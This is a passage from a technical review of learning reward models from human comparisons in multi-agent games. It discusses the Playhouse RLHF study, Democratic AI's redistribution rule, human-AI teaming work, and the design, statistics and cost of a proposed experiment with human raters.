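None of these studies fitted a BTL reward to comparisons of trajectories, so they can't show whether such a reward would match human judgement. A teamwork rating in Hanabi covers several games, so if someone gives a partner 12 out of 35, a learning algorithm can't trace the score to a particular game or move. Two people could also give the same rating for different reasons, one because the partner ignored hints and the other because it played too cautiously.

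Some of the data are closer to what preference learning needs. At the end of the Hanabi experiment, participants said which of their two partners they preferred playing with. Eight agents form 28 pairs, so 241 answers would give about nine per pair. That should be enough for a rough BTL ranking of the agents, but not for a reward on individual moves. McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment produced up to 590 choices between partners, each made after two short rounds. But a person may prefer the second partner because their own play had improved with practice. The recorded trajectory also includes the person's own actions, although the choice is about the partner.

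A score that agrees with people's preferences could also stop agreeing with them once an agent is trained to maximize it. Siu and colleagues hope to use their correlations to design rewards for better partners. Among the seven non-random Hanabi agents, those with more varied actions tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.30). But an agent rewarded for variety could earn the most by choosing moves at random, and the random agent had the lowest teamwork rating of all eight despite having the most varied actions.

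## Agents trained on human judgements in shared environments

In the partner studies, people rated the agents after training. A few other studies used human judgements to train an agent, which then shared a world with other players. Two of these studies also had people judge the result. The multi-agent benchmarks did not, except that researchers looked over samples of behaviour.

### Marking progress in a simulated house

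In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D home for two players. One player, the setter, asks questions or gives instructions, such as to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. The other, the solver, answers the questions or carries out the instructions. The agent always played the solver and first learned by imitating people in that role.

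Setters chose their own tasks, so two five-minute recordings could have almost nothing in common, and raters would have struggled to say which was better. Raters therefore judged moments within a single recording. They watched from the solver's viewpoint and marked where the solver got closer to completing the instruction, and where it made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. They made 5.1 million marks on nearly 365,000 recordings, about 14 per recording, and most recordings had only one rater.

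The reward model gives a utility U(t) to everything that has happened in a recording up to time t. If all the marks between t and a later time t′ are positive, the model treats the rater as preferring the later moment, with probability

P(t′ ≻ t) = σ(U(t′) − U(t)).

The model prefers the later of two moments if all the marks between them are positive, and the earlier if all are negative. Suppose a solver picks up the right object at 20 seconds, drops it at 40 and puts it in the right place at 60, and a rater marks the drop as negative and the other two events as positive. The model learns that 30 seconds is better than both 10 and 50. It learns nothing from comparing 10 with 50, because one positive and one negative mark lie between them. When there are no marks between two moments, a penalty keeps their utilities close together.

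The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t+1) − U(t), so the rewards over a whole episode add up to U(end) − U(start). To train the reward model, the researchers used human marks and, in about a third of cases, also an example of bad behaviour they created by swapping in the wrong instruction or reply.

During training, the agent acted freely in recreated episodes while the program replayed the human setter's original actions, so the setter couldn't answer questions or react to mistakes. A solver trained instead with setters that were themselves imitation-trained agents did equally well in live tests with people but worse on a set of hard scenarios.

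### How people judged the agent

The most important test paired the agent with people in real time. They gave it an average of 3.5 instructions in five minutes and judged whether each interaction had succeeded. The agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was 92% or 93% of the human success rate (the paper gives both figures) and significantly better than an agent trained only by imitation. Marks from raters watching recordings therefore produced behaviour that people interacting with the agent approved of, although the paper doesn't say whether the same individuals did both jobs.

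The imitation agent is a useful control that the Overcooked experiments with simulated labels lacked. In the Playhouse, further imitation training stopped helping on a test of placing one object next to another, but adding training on the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. The agent with this added training also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters when people judged recordings of both.

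A second control used scripted rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming a colour. Agents trained on these rewards did well on the six tasks but poorly in 162 scenarios drawn from interactions with people, where human judges decided whether each attempt had succeeded. This may be because the scripts covered only a few kinds of request, rather than because people disagreed with the scores. Even so, a good score on a programmed task can be a poor guide to how people judge an agent.

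Abramson and colleagues also repeated the whole cycle for one task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a new agent on the raters' marks, then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent and trained again. Each round produced a better agent, and by the second round people judged the agent more successful than human solvers. This supports the earlier finding that fresh feedback helps raters correct a policy. The two rounds required far more labelling than most game studies could collect.

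There is less evidence for the preference model itself. In the examples shown, the reward rises and falls around the moments that raters marked, but the paper reports no accuracy on held-out marks. The researchers also trained agents with a model that predicted positive and negative marks directly. These agents beat the imitation agent but did significantly worse than those trained with the Bradley-Terry model. This favours the Bradley-Terry model, although the alternative also gave agents a noisier signal because it sampled a mark at each step and used it as the reward.

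### Confidence is not the size of the progress

BTL's reliance on how often people choose each option causes a new problem when raters compare moments within a recording. The options are "before" and "after", so the reward for an event depends on how often raters mark it as progress and how often they mark it as a mistake.

Suppose 95% of raters' marks for picking up an onion are positive, compared with 80% for stepping aside to let a partner pass. The implied gains in utility are ln(95/5), or about 2.9, and ln(80/20), or about 1.4. Picking up the onion then earns about twice as much reward, even if stepping aside would save the whole dish. Raters are more confident that picking up the onion is progress, but they haven't judged how much progress it makes. Disagreement between raters would also reduce the reward for a big step, but not for a small step that everyone recognises as progress.

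Abramson and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Their method treats all marks as equally important, and raters may focus on what is easy to judge at the time. An agent could then avoid an action that often looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. In a team game, such actions might include leaving a finished dish on the counter for a better-placed partner to serve.

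The Playhouse study is the best evidence in this section that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to human judgements can train an agent that people approve of in a shared environment. But the judgement was fairly narrow. The setter's instruction defined success and the solver had no goal of its own, so raters never had to weigh one player's interests against another's.

### A rule that players voted for

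The players' interests conflict in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players. The learning agent sets this rule and is not one of the players.

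If the rule divides the fund equally, each coin a player contributes earns the group 1.6 coins but returns only 0.4 to that player. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player gains more by keeping their own coins. The researchers compared the trained rule with three existing ones. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally, the libertarian rule returns 1.6 times what each player contributed, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays each player in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed.

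In the unequal versions of the game, one player, called the head, gets 10 coins a round and the other three get fewer. Suppose the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each contribute all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins, and the three rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Payout to the head | Payout to each other player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
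| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

To find a rule that people would prefer, the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people in pilot games had contributed. These simulated players then voted between pairs of rules. In the pilot data, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to the coins they had received. Each simulated player therefore voted for rule A over rule B with probability

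P(A) = σ(1.4 × [relative payout under A − relative payout under B]),

where the relative payouts are sums over ten rounds. This is the BTL formula with 1.4 times the relative payout as the return. An extra 0.4 coins per round raises the relative payout of a player with 4 coins by 1 over the game, and so gives an 80% chance of a vote. For the head, the same 0.4 coins give a chance of only 64%.

Reinforcement learning then searched for the redistribution rule expected to win the most votes when paired with the liberal egalitarian rule. Like that rule, the learned rule paid people according to the share of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

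### From simulated votes to real ones

New groups of four people played ten rounds under the trained rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted between the two. Each rule's share of the votes determined the probability that the group would play under it again for money, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

| Rival | Votes for the trained rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
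| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained with rational players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The trained rule also beat human referees, with 62% of the votes. The referees were former players who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote. When coins were most unequally distributed, the trained rule got 47% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule and had no reliable advantage over it.

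When people vote between two rules they have played under, their choice has real consequences. They are comparing whole games, including everything the other players did in response to each rule. The trained policy won such a vote, so it clearly passed the most demanding test of a match, which is whether people approve of the policy. A policy trained hard on a model of human preferences could easily have exploited the model's errors and lost.

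The simulated votes also correctly identified the trained rule's strongest rival. In a tournament with simulated players, the liberal egalitarian rule beat every other rule in a wide family that included the libertarian and strict egalitarian ones. Among real people, it lost to the trained rule by less than those two did. This is encouraging for whether rankings transfer from simulated to real voters, but these simulated voters were based on human votes, unlike labels computed from a game's score.

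### What the voting model leaves out

Koster and colleagues chose one quantity that predicted pilot votes well, rather than fitting a flexible reward to the votes. They set the slope of their logistic model to 1.4 and found that a wide range of other slopes led to similar rules. So the study shows that a simple logistic model of preferences can be good enough to design a popular policy, but doesn't test whether maximum likelihood could have discovered what players cared about.

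The chosen quantity also differs from the players' score because it leaves out the coins they keep. A player who contributes all 10 coins and gets 12 back ends the round with 12, while a player who contributes nothing and gets 4 ends with 14. If two rules led to these results in every round, the voting model would almost always predict a vote for the first, although the second leaves the player with more coins. In the pilot games, payouts and total earnings probably rose and fell together most of the time, so this would rarely have mattered.

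People also gave less weight to fairness between players when they voted than the economic experiments described earlier might suggest. According to the study's preprint, statistical models of the votes fitted less well when they included inequality or the other players' payouts. But the players had money at stake and had each just seen how a rule affected them, so spectators might have judged the same games differently.

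In the comparison with "rational" players, the researchers replaced the imitation networks with players that adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings, and trained a new redistribution rule with them. The new rule paid mostly the three poorer players. With real people, the richer head player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and 57% preferred the original rule. Human preference data does not explain this difference, because according to the preprint, the rational players voted by the same formula as the imitation networks, taken from human votes, and differed only in how they played.

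A correct model of preferences can still lead to a poor policy if the simulated players behave unlike people. Fixing the labels alone might therefore not be enough in games where agents train with recordings of other AI agents, as in the benchmarks. When all four players had equal coins, the two rules did about equally well, so the problem doesn't arise in every game.

People also learn while they play, and the trained rule seems to have made use of this. *Deep mechanism design*, a later account of the game, reports that when everyone had the same number of coins, the agent overcompensated contributions, presumably so that players learned more quickly that contributing pays. This rule got more votes than the libertarian one, although the libertarian rule would have been enough for perfectly informed, rational players.

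Adding up votes combines preferences explicitly, unlike pooling everyone's labels in a single reward model. But Koster and colleagues point out that voting can favour a majority at the expense of a minority. The head player is always outnumbered three to one, and is protected here mainly because the others lose money when the head stops contributing. In a game where the majority didn't need the minority's cooperation, the same objective could produce a very different rule.

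### Preference learning for human-AI teams

Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) came closer to the standard BTL setup in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, but they didn't train their agents on human labels. In their two-player game, a person and an AI agent share one reward. The reward depends on the state and both players' actions, so it can include the person's goals for the team and preferences about how each player should behave. The agent has to learn this reward from the person's comparisons of joint plays.

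In this arrangement, the person judges plays in which they are also one of the players. The agent needs information about what the person would do. Without it, the agent has to simulate the person's actions, and a comparison may then depend on whether the simulated partner happened to do something useful. Suppose the agent makes the same moves in two clips, but the simulated partner delivers a dish in only one. The rater will probably prefer that clip, though the label doesn't measure how well the agent played.

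The experiments used simulated driving and walking robots whose joints were divided between two controllers. Programs played the human's part and answered the comparisons, using handmade rewards for driving and the environment score for the robots. The agents did best when the simulated person followed a single policy and the agent had access to it throughout training. They did worse when the simulated person switched between three policies. Performance dropped sharply when access to the simulated person's actions ran out and random actions replaced them.

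A separate study had 20 people play a game based on Overcooked with a helper agent. In one condition, they had to adapt to the helper, and in the other they followed a fixed plan. Everyone completed the task with the plan. In the adaptive condition, ten people succeeded by fetching a bowl themselves instead of taking the one the helper passed. Six took the helper's bowl, and only two of those six finished. People took 93 seconds on average in the adaptive condition, compared with 46 with the plan, and they reported more frustration.

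Bhambri and colleagues conclude that people find a fixed strategy easier than adapting. But the game highlighted the plan's next action in red, so participants may simply have found it easier to be told what to do. Their questionnaire answers were not used to train anything. The study gives a good reason to record what the human partner intended along with each label, but it doesn't show whether a learned reward matches human judgement.

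### Several agents and one person's comments

Two searches, limited to arXiv papers since January 2025, found no study that fits a reward to human comparisons in a game with several learning agents. Mu and colleagues cite several other preference-based methods from 2025 for training multiple agents, so a study with human labels may well exist outside these results.

The searches did find one study, *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), that trains several agents on another kind of human feedback. Three agents learn to prepare and deliver salads in a version of Overcooked. Training pauses up to five times so that a person can watch the agents and comment on their play. For example, the person might write that the red chef should fetch the onion. A language model identifies the agent the comment refers to and selects a suitable reward from a set of templates. In this case, the red chef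 would lose reward for being far from the onion.

Comments like this avoid two problems with comparisons, because people can use them to specify which agent should change and to request behaviour that no recorded play contains. In the kitchen layout with a partition, teams making the harder salad had an average return of 103 with repeated comments and 43 with comments only at the start, though each average comes from only three training runs. This fits the finding from the Playhouse that letting people respond to what agents have just learned helps.

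The game's score determines how much the comments count. If a new reward leads to a higher score, the algorithm raises its weight, and otherwise lowers it. This protects the agents from bad advice. In a test with comments that wrongly praised the team, the agents did only slightly worse than agents trained without feedback.

The same protection weakens any advice that conflicts with the score. Suppose a person asks the red chef to do less of the work because the others are idle, and the team then delivers fewer salads. The algorithm would treat the comment as harmful and give it less weight, even if the person thought the fairer team was better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also measured success by the score and didn't ask people to judge the trained teams. Their results show that people can help several agents score more, but the method would have trouble learning a preference that the score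 doesn't reflect.

### One learner or several

In the Playhouse and the investment game, only one agent learned from the reward or the votes. Everyone else was part of that agent's environment, even if they reacted to what it did. Several agents with separate interests can fail together even when each agent's reward is accurate.

Suppose two people each instruct their own agent in a kitchen with one stove. An agent makes 3 points of progress if it takes the stove while the other waits. An agent that waits makes 1 point, because it can still chop vegetables. If both try to take the stove, they block each other and make no progress.

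| | Agent 2 takes the stove | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes the stove** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

Even if raters marked each agent's progress perfectly, both agents would learn to take the stove if each trained beside a replayed partner who waits, much as the Playhouse agent trained beside a replayed setter. When the two played together, each would get 0, which neither person wants.

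Training the agents together could avoid the collision, because there are two equilibria in which one agent takes the stove and the other waits. But neither person's marks determine whose dish should come first. Someone would have to judge the joint outcome, and the two separate rewards don't contain that judgement, however accurate they are. A vote between the two people wouldn't settle it if each wanted their own dish first. Under the rules of the investment game, a one-to-one tie would be broken at random.

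## What an experiment with real raters would have to show

The parts of a proper test already exist. Zhang and colleagues built a pipeline that trains a team from per-player labels, Metcalf and colleagues had a crowd and a program label the same clips, and Siu and colleagues had people rate agents without knowing which was which. The missing experiment would combine these parts, with one group of people supplying the comparisons and another judging the trained agents. It would also need controls, because a team can play well without having learned anything from the labels.

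### Two games and what to record

Overcooked is a sensible choice of cooperative game because its good results with simulated labels are the hardest to interpret. Coins would suit the general-sum case because it has simple rules, one-minute rounds and players whose interests conflict. Suppose the red player collects four red coins and two blue ones, while the blue player collects four blue ones. Red gets 6 points and blue gets 0. If both had collected only their own four coins, they would have had 4 points each. The first game is better by red's points, but the second is better by blue's points and by the team total.

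In Coins, agents trained only on their own points would take every coin they could reach, so their recordings wouldn't contain the restrained play that raters may prefer. The experimenters therefore need agents with different aims. Some Coins agents could train on their own points and others on the team total. In Overcooked, some could train on the number of dishes served and others on the same count minus a penalty when one cook does most of the work.

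To get close to unilateral coverage, the experimenters also record each trained team with one member replaced. The substitute could be an idle agent, a random agent, a half-trained agent, or an agent trained to do as well as possible against that particular partner. With two seats and four substitutes, each aim gives eight kinds of deviation plus the intact team, so the two aims give 18 kinds of play per game. If the experimenters record 960 plays, as Zhang and colleagues did for each Overcooked dataset, they get about 53 of each kind. Other deviations will be missing, but the agent trained against its partner is the most likely to reveal whether a player would gain by switching.

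Some pairs should start from the same saved moment, with one player's policy replaced and the other's unchanged. Krupa and Bemporad similarly hold the other players' decisions fixed when they ask their questions. In a game with many steps, the partner may still react to the change, but raters can see which player caused the difference.

### The same pairs for every rater

Two thousand pairs per game would be a realistic number for fitting the reward. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform and benchmark for learning from human feedback, collected that many crowd-labelled pairs for each of its five Atari games.

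Spectators watch both recorded games and say which pair of players did better together. The people who label as players first play several rounds, then are assigned a seat and say which of the two games they would rather have played from that seat. This is still role-play, since they weren't in those games. As a check, some people should also compare rounds they have just played together, and spectators and the program should label the same pairs of rounds.

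The program labels every pair twice, once always preferring the higher score and once with enough random errors that it disagrees with the score as often as people do. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), human raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of labels, and simulated errors at those rates did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. So if human labels produce a worse policy than perfect simulated ones, careless answers could be the whole reason. The raters probably disagree with the score systematically if their labels produce a different policy from equally noisy simulated ones.

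Raters shouldn't see the score. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed its five volunteers each clip's return to consult when they were unsure. Doing this would pull labels towards the score on close pairs, where differences between human judgement and the score are easiest to miss. Raters should also be able to answer "equally good" or "can't tell", as in Metcalf and colleagues' study. There, "can't tell" was the most common answer for up to 27 of the 200 pairs in a round, so the experimenters should prepare about 15% more pairs than they need.

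All raters should get the same description of what the agents can do, because *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* found that simple interventions can change raters' beliefs about the agents' abilities. The experimenters should also shuffle the pairs among raters and finish collecting labels before they train any policy, because Christiano and colleagues suspected that their contractors' uneven pace had concentrated labels in narrow parts of the games. Each label needs an anonymous rater number. Chhan and colleagues point out that public datasets of diverse preferences usually omit this, which makes it hard to tell a careless rater from one with a different goal.

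### Is the reward model seeing enough?

Zhang and colleagues' reward network takes the state and one agent's own action as inputs, so it may miss preferences about combinations of actions, although later states often reveal what the partner did. The experimenters should fit three versions to each set of labels. The first would use these inputs, the second would use both players' actions, and the third would also include the history of the game and the running scores. If predictions improve with more inputs, the first version failed because it lacked information, and the BTL assumption may still hold.

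The experiment also needs a test with a known answer. A program can imitate a spectator who dislikes unequal points and whose choices follow the BTL model exactly. If a reward model can't recover that spectator's reward from 2,000 labels, its failure with human labels wouldn't be evidence about people.

### Ruling out imitation

The recordings may have guided the Overcooked teams more than the learned reward did. There is good evidence that this can happen with a single agent. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewards in recorded data with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, agents trained on these wrong rewards often did much better than agents that imitated the data. Some beat agents trained on the true reward.

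Their explanation has two parts. Offline algorithms avoid actions whose consequences the data don't show, so the agent tries to stay in familiar situations. And recorded data often consist mostly of sensible behaviour, so staying in familiar situations produces sensible behaviour whatever the reward. Recordings that stop early after a failure strengthen this effect, because a cautious algorithm then favours the longer, more successful ones. The games should therefore run to full length even when the players do badly.

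The experimenters can screen their recordings before they pay for any labels. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) compared training on the true reward with training on uninformative baselines, such as a reward of zero everywhere or the average reward at every step. On one hopping dataset, the true reward scored 1,152 and the constant average scored 1,193, so that dataset can't show whether a learned reward is any good. On a small maze, the scores were 104 and 57, so the reward clearly mattered.

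Shin and colleagues chose datasets by comparing the score achieved with the true reward to the scores achieved with baseline rewards. They divided its gap to the best baseline score by its gap to the worst, and used 20% as their threshold. Suppose an Overcooked team scores 240 with the true reward, 230 with a zero reward, which is the best baseline, and 0 with the worst baseline. The ratio is 10/240, or about 4%, so the dataset fails. More varied recordings should raise the ratio, since both papers found that rewards matter more when the data are broad.

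After collecting the human labels, the experimenters should also train teams on the learned reward multiplied by −1 and on a reward fitted to shuffled labels. They should include a team that uses the imitation network as its policy. If people like these teams as much as the ones trained on the reward learned from the real labels, the labels made no useful difference.

### What would refute each claim

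The experimenters should write down the refuting results before they see any data, because with this many comparisons something will look encouraging.

| Claim | Measure | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward predicts human choices | Share of answers on new plays that match the reward's prediction | Clearly more than 5 points below the share that match the majority's choice |
| Choices follow the BTL model | Log-odds along chains of three plays; predicted against actual choice rates | Log-odds that don't add up, or predicted rates that are consistently wrong |
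| Simulated labels rank methods as people would | Pairs of methods that keep their order | Large differences that reverse and stay reversed when training is repeated |
| People approve of the trained policies | Choices by new people who don't know how the agents were trained | No preference over the imitation and wrong-reward teams |

The share of correct predictions can't test the BTL formula, because it depends only on which option the model gives the higher probability. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one play. Models that predict 60%, 80% and 95% for that play all match the same 80% of answers, but their average log losses are 0.59, 0.50 and 0.64, with the lowest loss for the correct prediction of 80%. The additivity test on chains of three plays then checks whether any set of scores could fit the choices.

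For the final judgement, spectators watch pairs of trained teams, and players play alongside the agents. Siu and colleagues' procedure would suit the players. They quizzed participants on pictures of game positions, screened out those who gave too many wrong answers, and randomised the order of the partners. They also asked separately which bot people preferred and which was the better player. People could prefer one agent but judge another the better player, so the experimenters should choose the main question in advance.

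### How many answers are enough?

If 280 of 400 independent answers match the reward's prediction, the rate is 70% and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or about 4.5 points either way. The answers are independent only if the 400 pairs are made from 800 different plays, none of which the reward model has seen, and a different rater judges each pair.

Fresh recordings are cheap, but 400 raters who each answer once aren't. If each rater gives m answers, the variance grows by a factor of

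1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same rater, in terms of whether they match the prediction. With 40 raters, ten answers each and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The 400 answers are then worth about 210 independent ones, and the margin grows to 6.2 points. With 20 raters and 20 answers each, it is about 7.7 points.

400 answers are barely enough to apply the 5-point criterion. Suppose the majority's choice matches 85% of individual answers, so the threshold is 80%. Allowing for the margin of error, a reward that matches 75% is clearly below the threshold, and one that matches 84% is only just distinguishable from it. A result near 80% would be inconclusive. Quadrupling the number of independent pairs would halve the margin.

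The rate at which raters agree with each other is too low a bar for judging the reward. If, in each pair, 85% of raters favour the same option, two raters agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15², the chance that both choose it or both reject it). A reward that always predicted the majority's choice would match 85% of answers, so one that matched 76% would beat the agreement rate and still have 9 points to gain.

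Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed in simulations that a model can agree with raters more than they agree with each other. Two simulated raters each labelled half of the 1,000 training examples and all 100 test examples. A model fitted to their training labels reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.67 against the raters, who scored 0.58 against each other. Two noisy raters can disagree because either makes an error, while the model always predicts the label it estimates to be most likely. The advantage can disappear if the model's inputs lack information that the raters use, which is another reason to vary the reward model's inputs.

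The true ceiling can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone either. If 95% of raters favour one option in half the pairs and 75% do in the rest, the ceiling is still 85%, but two raters now agree 76.5% of the time. The experimenters need several answers to each test pair to estimate the ceiling, but for fitting the reward, one answer to each of many pairs is probably a better use of the money.

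The experiment also needs enough training runs. If 400 people compare one team trained on human labels with one trained on simulated labels, the result applies only to those two teams. *Uni-RLHF* averaged three runs per method. In the game Breakout, crowd labels gave a score of 33.5 and simulated labels gave 3.0, a difference large enough to detect with three runs. In Boxing, the scores were 64.5 and 62.4, with standard deviations of about 11 and 8. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take roughly 300 runs with each type of label. About 17 runs of each are enough when the difference is as large as the standard deviation, so 20 would be a reasonable minimum. Each judge should be assigned a run at random.

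Small human studies have the same weakness. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts tried two labelling tools, and the new one produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the tools were equally good, the new one would still win at least seven of ten sessions 17% of the time. The paper says the sample is too small to claim significance.

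### How many methods are enough?

A random order of four methods matches a given order once in 24 times, or 4.2%. An exact match would only just pass the usual 5% threshold. If two neighbouring methods swapped places because of training noise, the result would no longer pass, since 4 of the 24 orders are at least that close. Testing more methods leaves room for a few reversals:

| Methods | Possible orders | Reversed pairs allowed | Chance of passing at random |
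|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 0 of 6 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 120 | 1 of 10 | 4.2% |
| 6 | 720 | 2 of 15 | 2.8% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 4 of 21 | 3.5% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 6 of 28 | 3.1% |

Eight methods would therefore be a much better test, but only if they differ from one another. Suppose the experimenters combine four reward models with two policy algorithms, and one algorithm is always better. Then 16 of the 28 pairs of methods keep their order for that reason alone. Even if the reward models ranked at random, the whole set would pass more than half the time.

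Passing also shows only that the two orders are related. A researcher choosing one method cares most about whether the top-ranked method stays on top, so four reversals near the top matter more than four near the bottom.

Moving from the usual benchmarks to the human standard changes both the training labels and the grading. If the methods then rank differently, the experimenters won't know whether the labels or the grading caused it unless they also test the mixed cases. They should grade teams trained on human labels by score, and have people judge teams trained on simulated labels.

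The human ranking will be the less precise of the two. If 300 people each play with three agents and rank them, they provide 900 pairwise comparisons, and each of eight methods appears in 225 of them. Even if all the answers were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 6.5 percentage points. The experiment should therefore treat methods with close win rates as tied and count a reversal only when the difference is clear.

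### Long games and difficult questions

A 400-step Overcooked game lasts about 57 seconds at seven steps a second, so a rater can compare only about 30 pairs of games an hour. Clips of 50 steps would last seven seconds and allow perhaps six times as many comparisons, but they would also separate actions from their consequences. A cook who fetches an onion in one clip may make a dish possible three clips later, which a rater who sees only the first clip can't know.

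The experimenters can test whether comparisons of clips can replace comparisons of whole games. They fit one reward to each kind of comparison, add up the clip-based reward over new whole games, and see which reward better predicts people's choices between those games. If the clip-based reward does as well, researchers could use clips for games too long to watch. If it does worse with the same amount of rater time, people may be judging whole games by something that a sum over clips doesn't capture.

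Asking about each player separately doubles the number of questions and forces raters to decide who caused what. A team question is quicker but doesn't reveal whose interests the answer reflects. In Overcooked, the experimenters could ask both kinds of question about the same plays. If the sum of the two players' rewards predicts the team answers as well as a reward fitted directly to those answers, per-player labels lose nothing. In Coins, there is no reason to expect the two to predict equally well, and the experiment should also measure the difference.

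Choosing queries actively could reduce the number of labels needed. Shin and colleagues trained several reward models and requested labels for the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In their results with perfect simulated labels, this beat random choice on four of the five datasets they had selected as suitable. On the fifth, a traffic-merging task, random choice did better (110 against 89, where 100 is the score with the true reward).

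Disagreement between two models matters little if one gives a play a 51% chance of winning and the other gives it 49%, because both predictions are close to a coin flip. If they give 90% and 10%, a rater's answer would show which is wrong. Information gain separates these cases by subtracting the models' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their averaged prediction. It is almost zero in the first case and 0.53 bits in the second. In Shin and colleagues' tests, though, the simpler disagreement rule did better on three of the five datasets.

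Choosing queries based on earlier answers is a particular problem for this experiment because spectators, players and the program would soon label different pairs, as happened after the first round in Metcalf and colleagues' study. The experimenters could instead use models fitted to several kinds of simulated rater to choose one list of training pairs for everyone. The test pairs should still be random, because a test made up of closely matched pairs would understate how well the reward predicts ordinary choices.

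### What it would cost

Suppose each game needs 2,000 training pairs labelled once from each of three viewpoints (two seats and a spectator), which would take 6,000 answers. Collecting five answers from each viewpoint on 400 test pairs would take another 6,000, and ten chains of three plays, with 100 spectator answers for each of the three pairs in a chain, would take 3,000. That is 15,000 answers per game. At 30 answers an hour, labelling both games would take 1,000 hours and cost $15,000 at an assumed $15 an hour.

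However, labelling takes up only part of a session. In the study of the two labelling tools, ten people each spent 42 minutes giving feedback in a session of about two hours. At that ratio, 1,000 hours of labels would take nearly 2,900 hours of people's time and cost about $43,000. Paying another 700 people per game to spend an hour each on the final judgements would add $21,000. The total of about $64,000, which leaves out staff, computing and the smaller study of people's own games, is a moderate research budget. For comparison, Siu and colleagues' payment rules capped the total for their 245 participants at $7,350.

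Raters' boredom may limit the experiment more than money does. *CRED* (2026) tested a way of choosing queries for robots, using 25 human participants. It asked only six questions per task in each condition and limited the number of conditions to avoid fatigue. Shin and colleagues did get 100 answers from each of six people in a pilot study, but they used short snippets and a shared goal. Pooling everyone's labels worked better in that study than using most individuals' labels alone. Pooling could do harm in Coins, where the two seats have different goals.

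The experimenters could start with one game, 500 pairs and only spectators as raters. This would show whether people can answer the question consistently and whether the recordings pass the wrong-reward test, but it wouldn't settle whether rankings transfer. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a single-agent study at this scale, in which eight people rated a fixed set of clips and the researchers trained two methods on the ratings. The raters often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, so a pilot should show some pairs twice to check for inconsistency.

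### Possible results and what they would mean

| Pattern | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The reward predicts new choices nearly as well as the majority does, new people like its policies, and methods keep their order | BTL learning works for these raters and games, and simulated labels are good enough for choosing methods |
| The reward predicts well, but people dislike its policies | Training exploited errors in the reward, or the recordings were too narrow |
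| The reward predicts poorly, although people repeat their answers | People have firm preferences that this model can't express |
| The reward predicts poorly, and people don't repeat their answers | The question is unclear or the plays are too similar |
| People like the policies, but also like those trained on the reversed reward | The recordings produced the good play |
| Players' and spectators' rewards each predict their own group but not the other | There is no single human judgement to recover, and someone has to choose whose to use |
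| Human labels and equally noisy simulated labels give the same rewards and policies | The score is an adequate substitute in this game |

If people dislike the policies trained on an accurate reward, the experimenters should check the team trained on the environment score from the same recordings. If that team also fails at its own task, the recordings or the policy algorithm are probably the cause. If it succeeds, the learned reward is the more likely problem, and the experimenters should have people label the new policies' play and then refit the reward.

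If the reward predicts poorly even though the raters are consistent, the experimenters should first give the model more of the game's history. If this doesn't help, they can fit models based on regret, ties or cyclic preferences to the same data. A better fit from one of these would show that the BTL setup was the problem, at least for that question and those raters.

The results could also differ between the two games. The partner studies suggest that score and judgement are more likely to agree in Overcooked than in Coins. Such a difference would fit the idea that conflicts of interest make score and judgement disagree, but the games also differ in their maps, tasks and pace. A version of Coins in which both players receive the team total would remove the conflict while keeping everything else the same.
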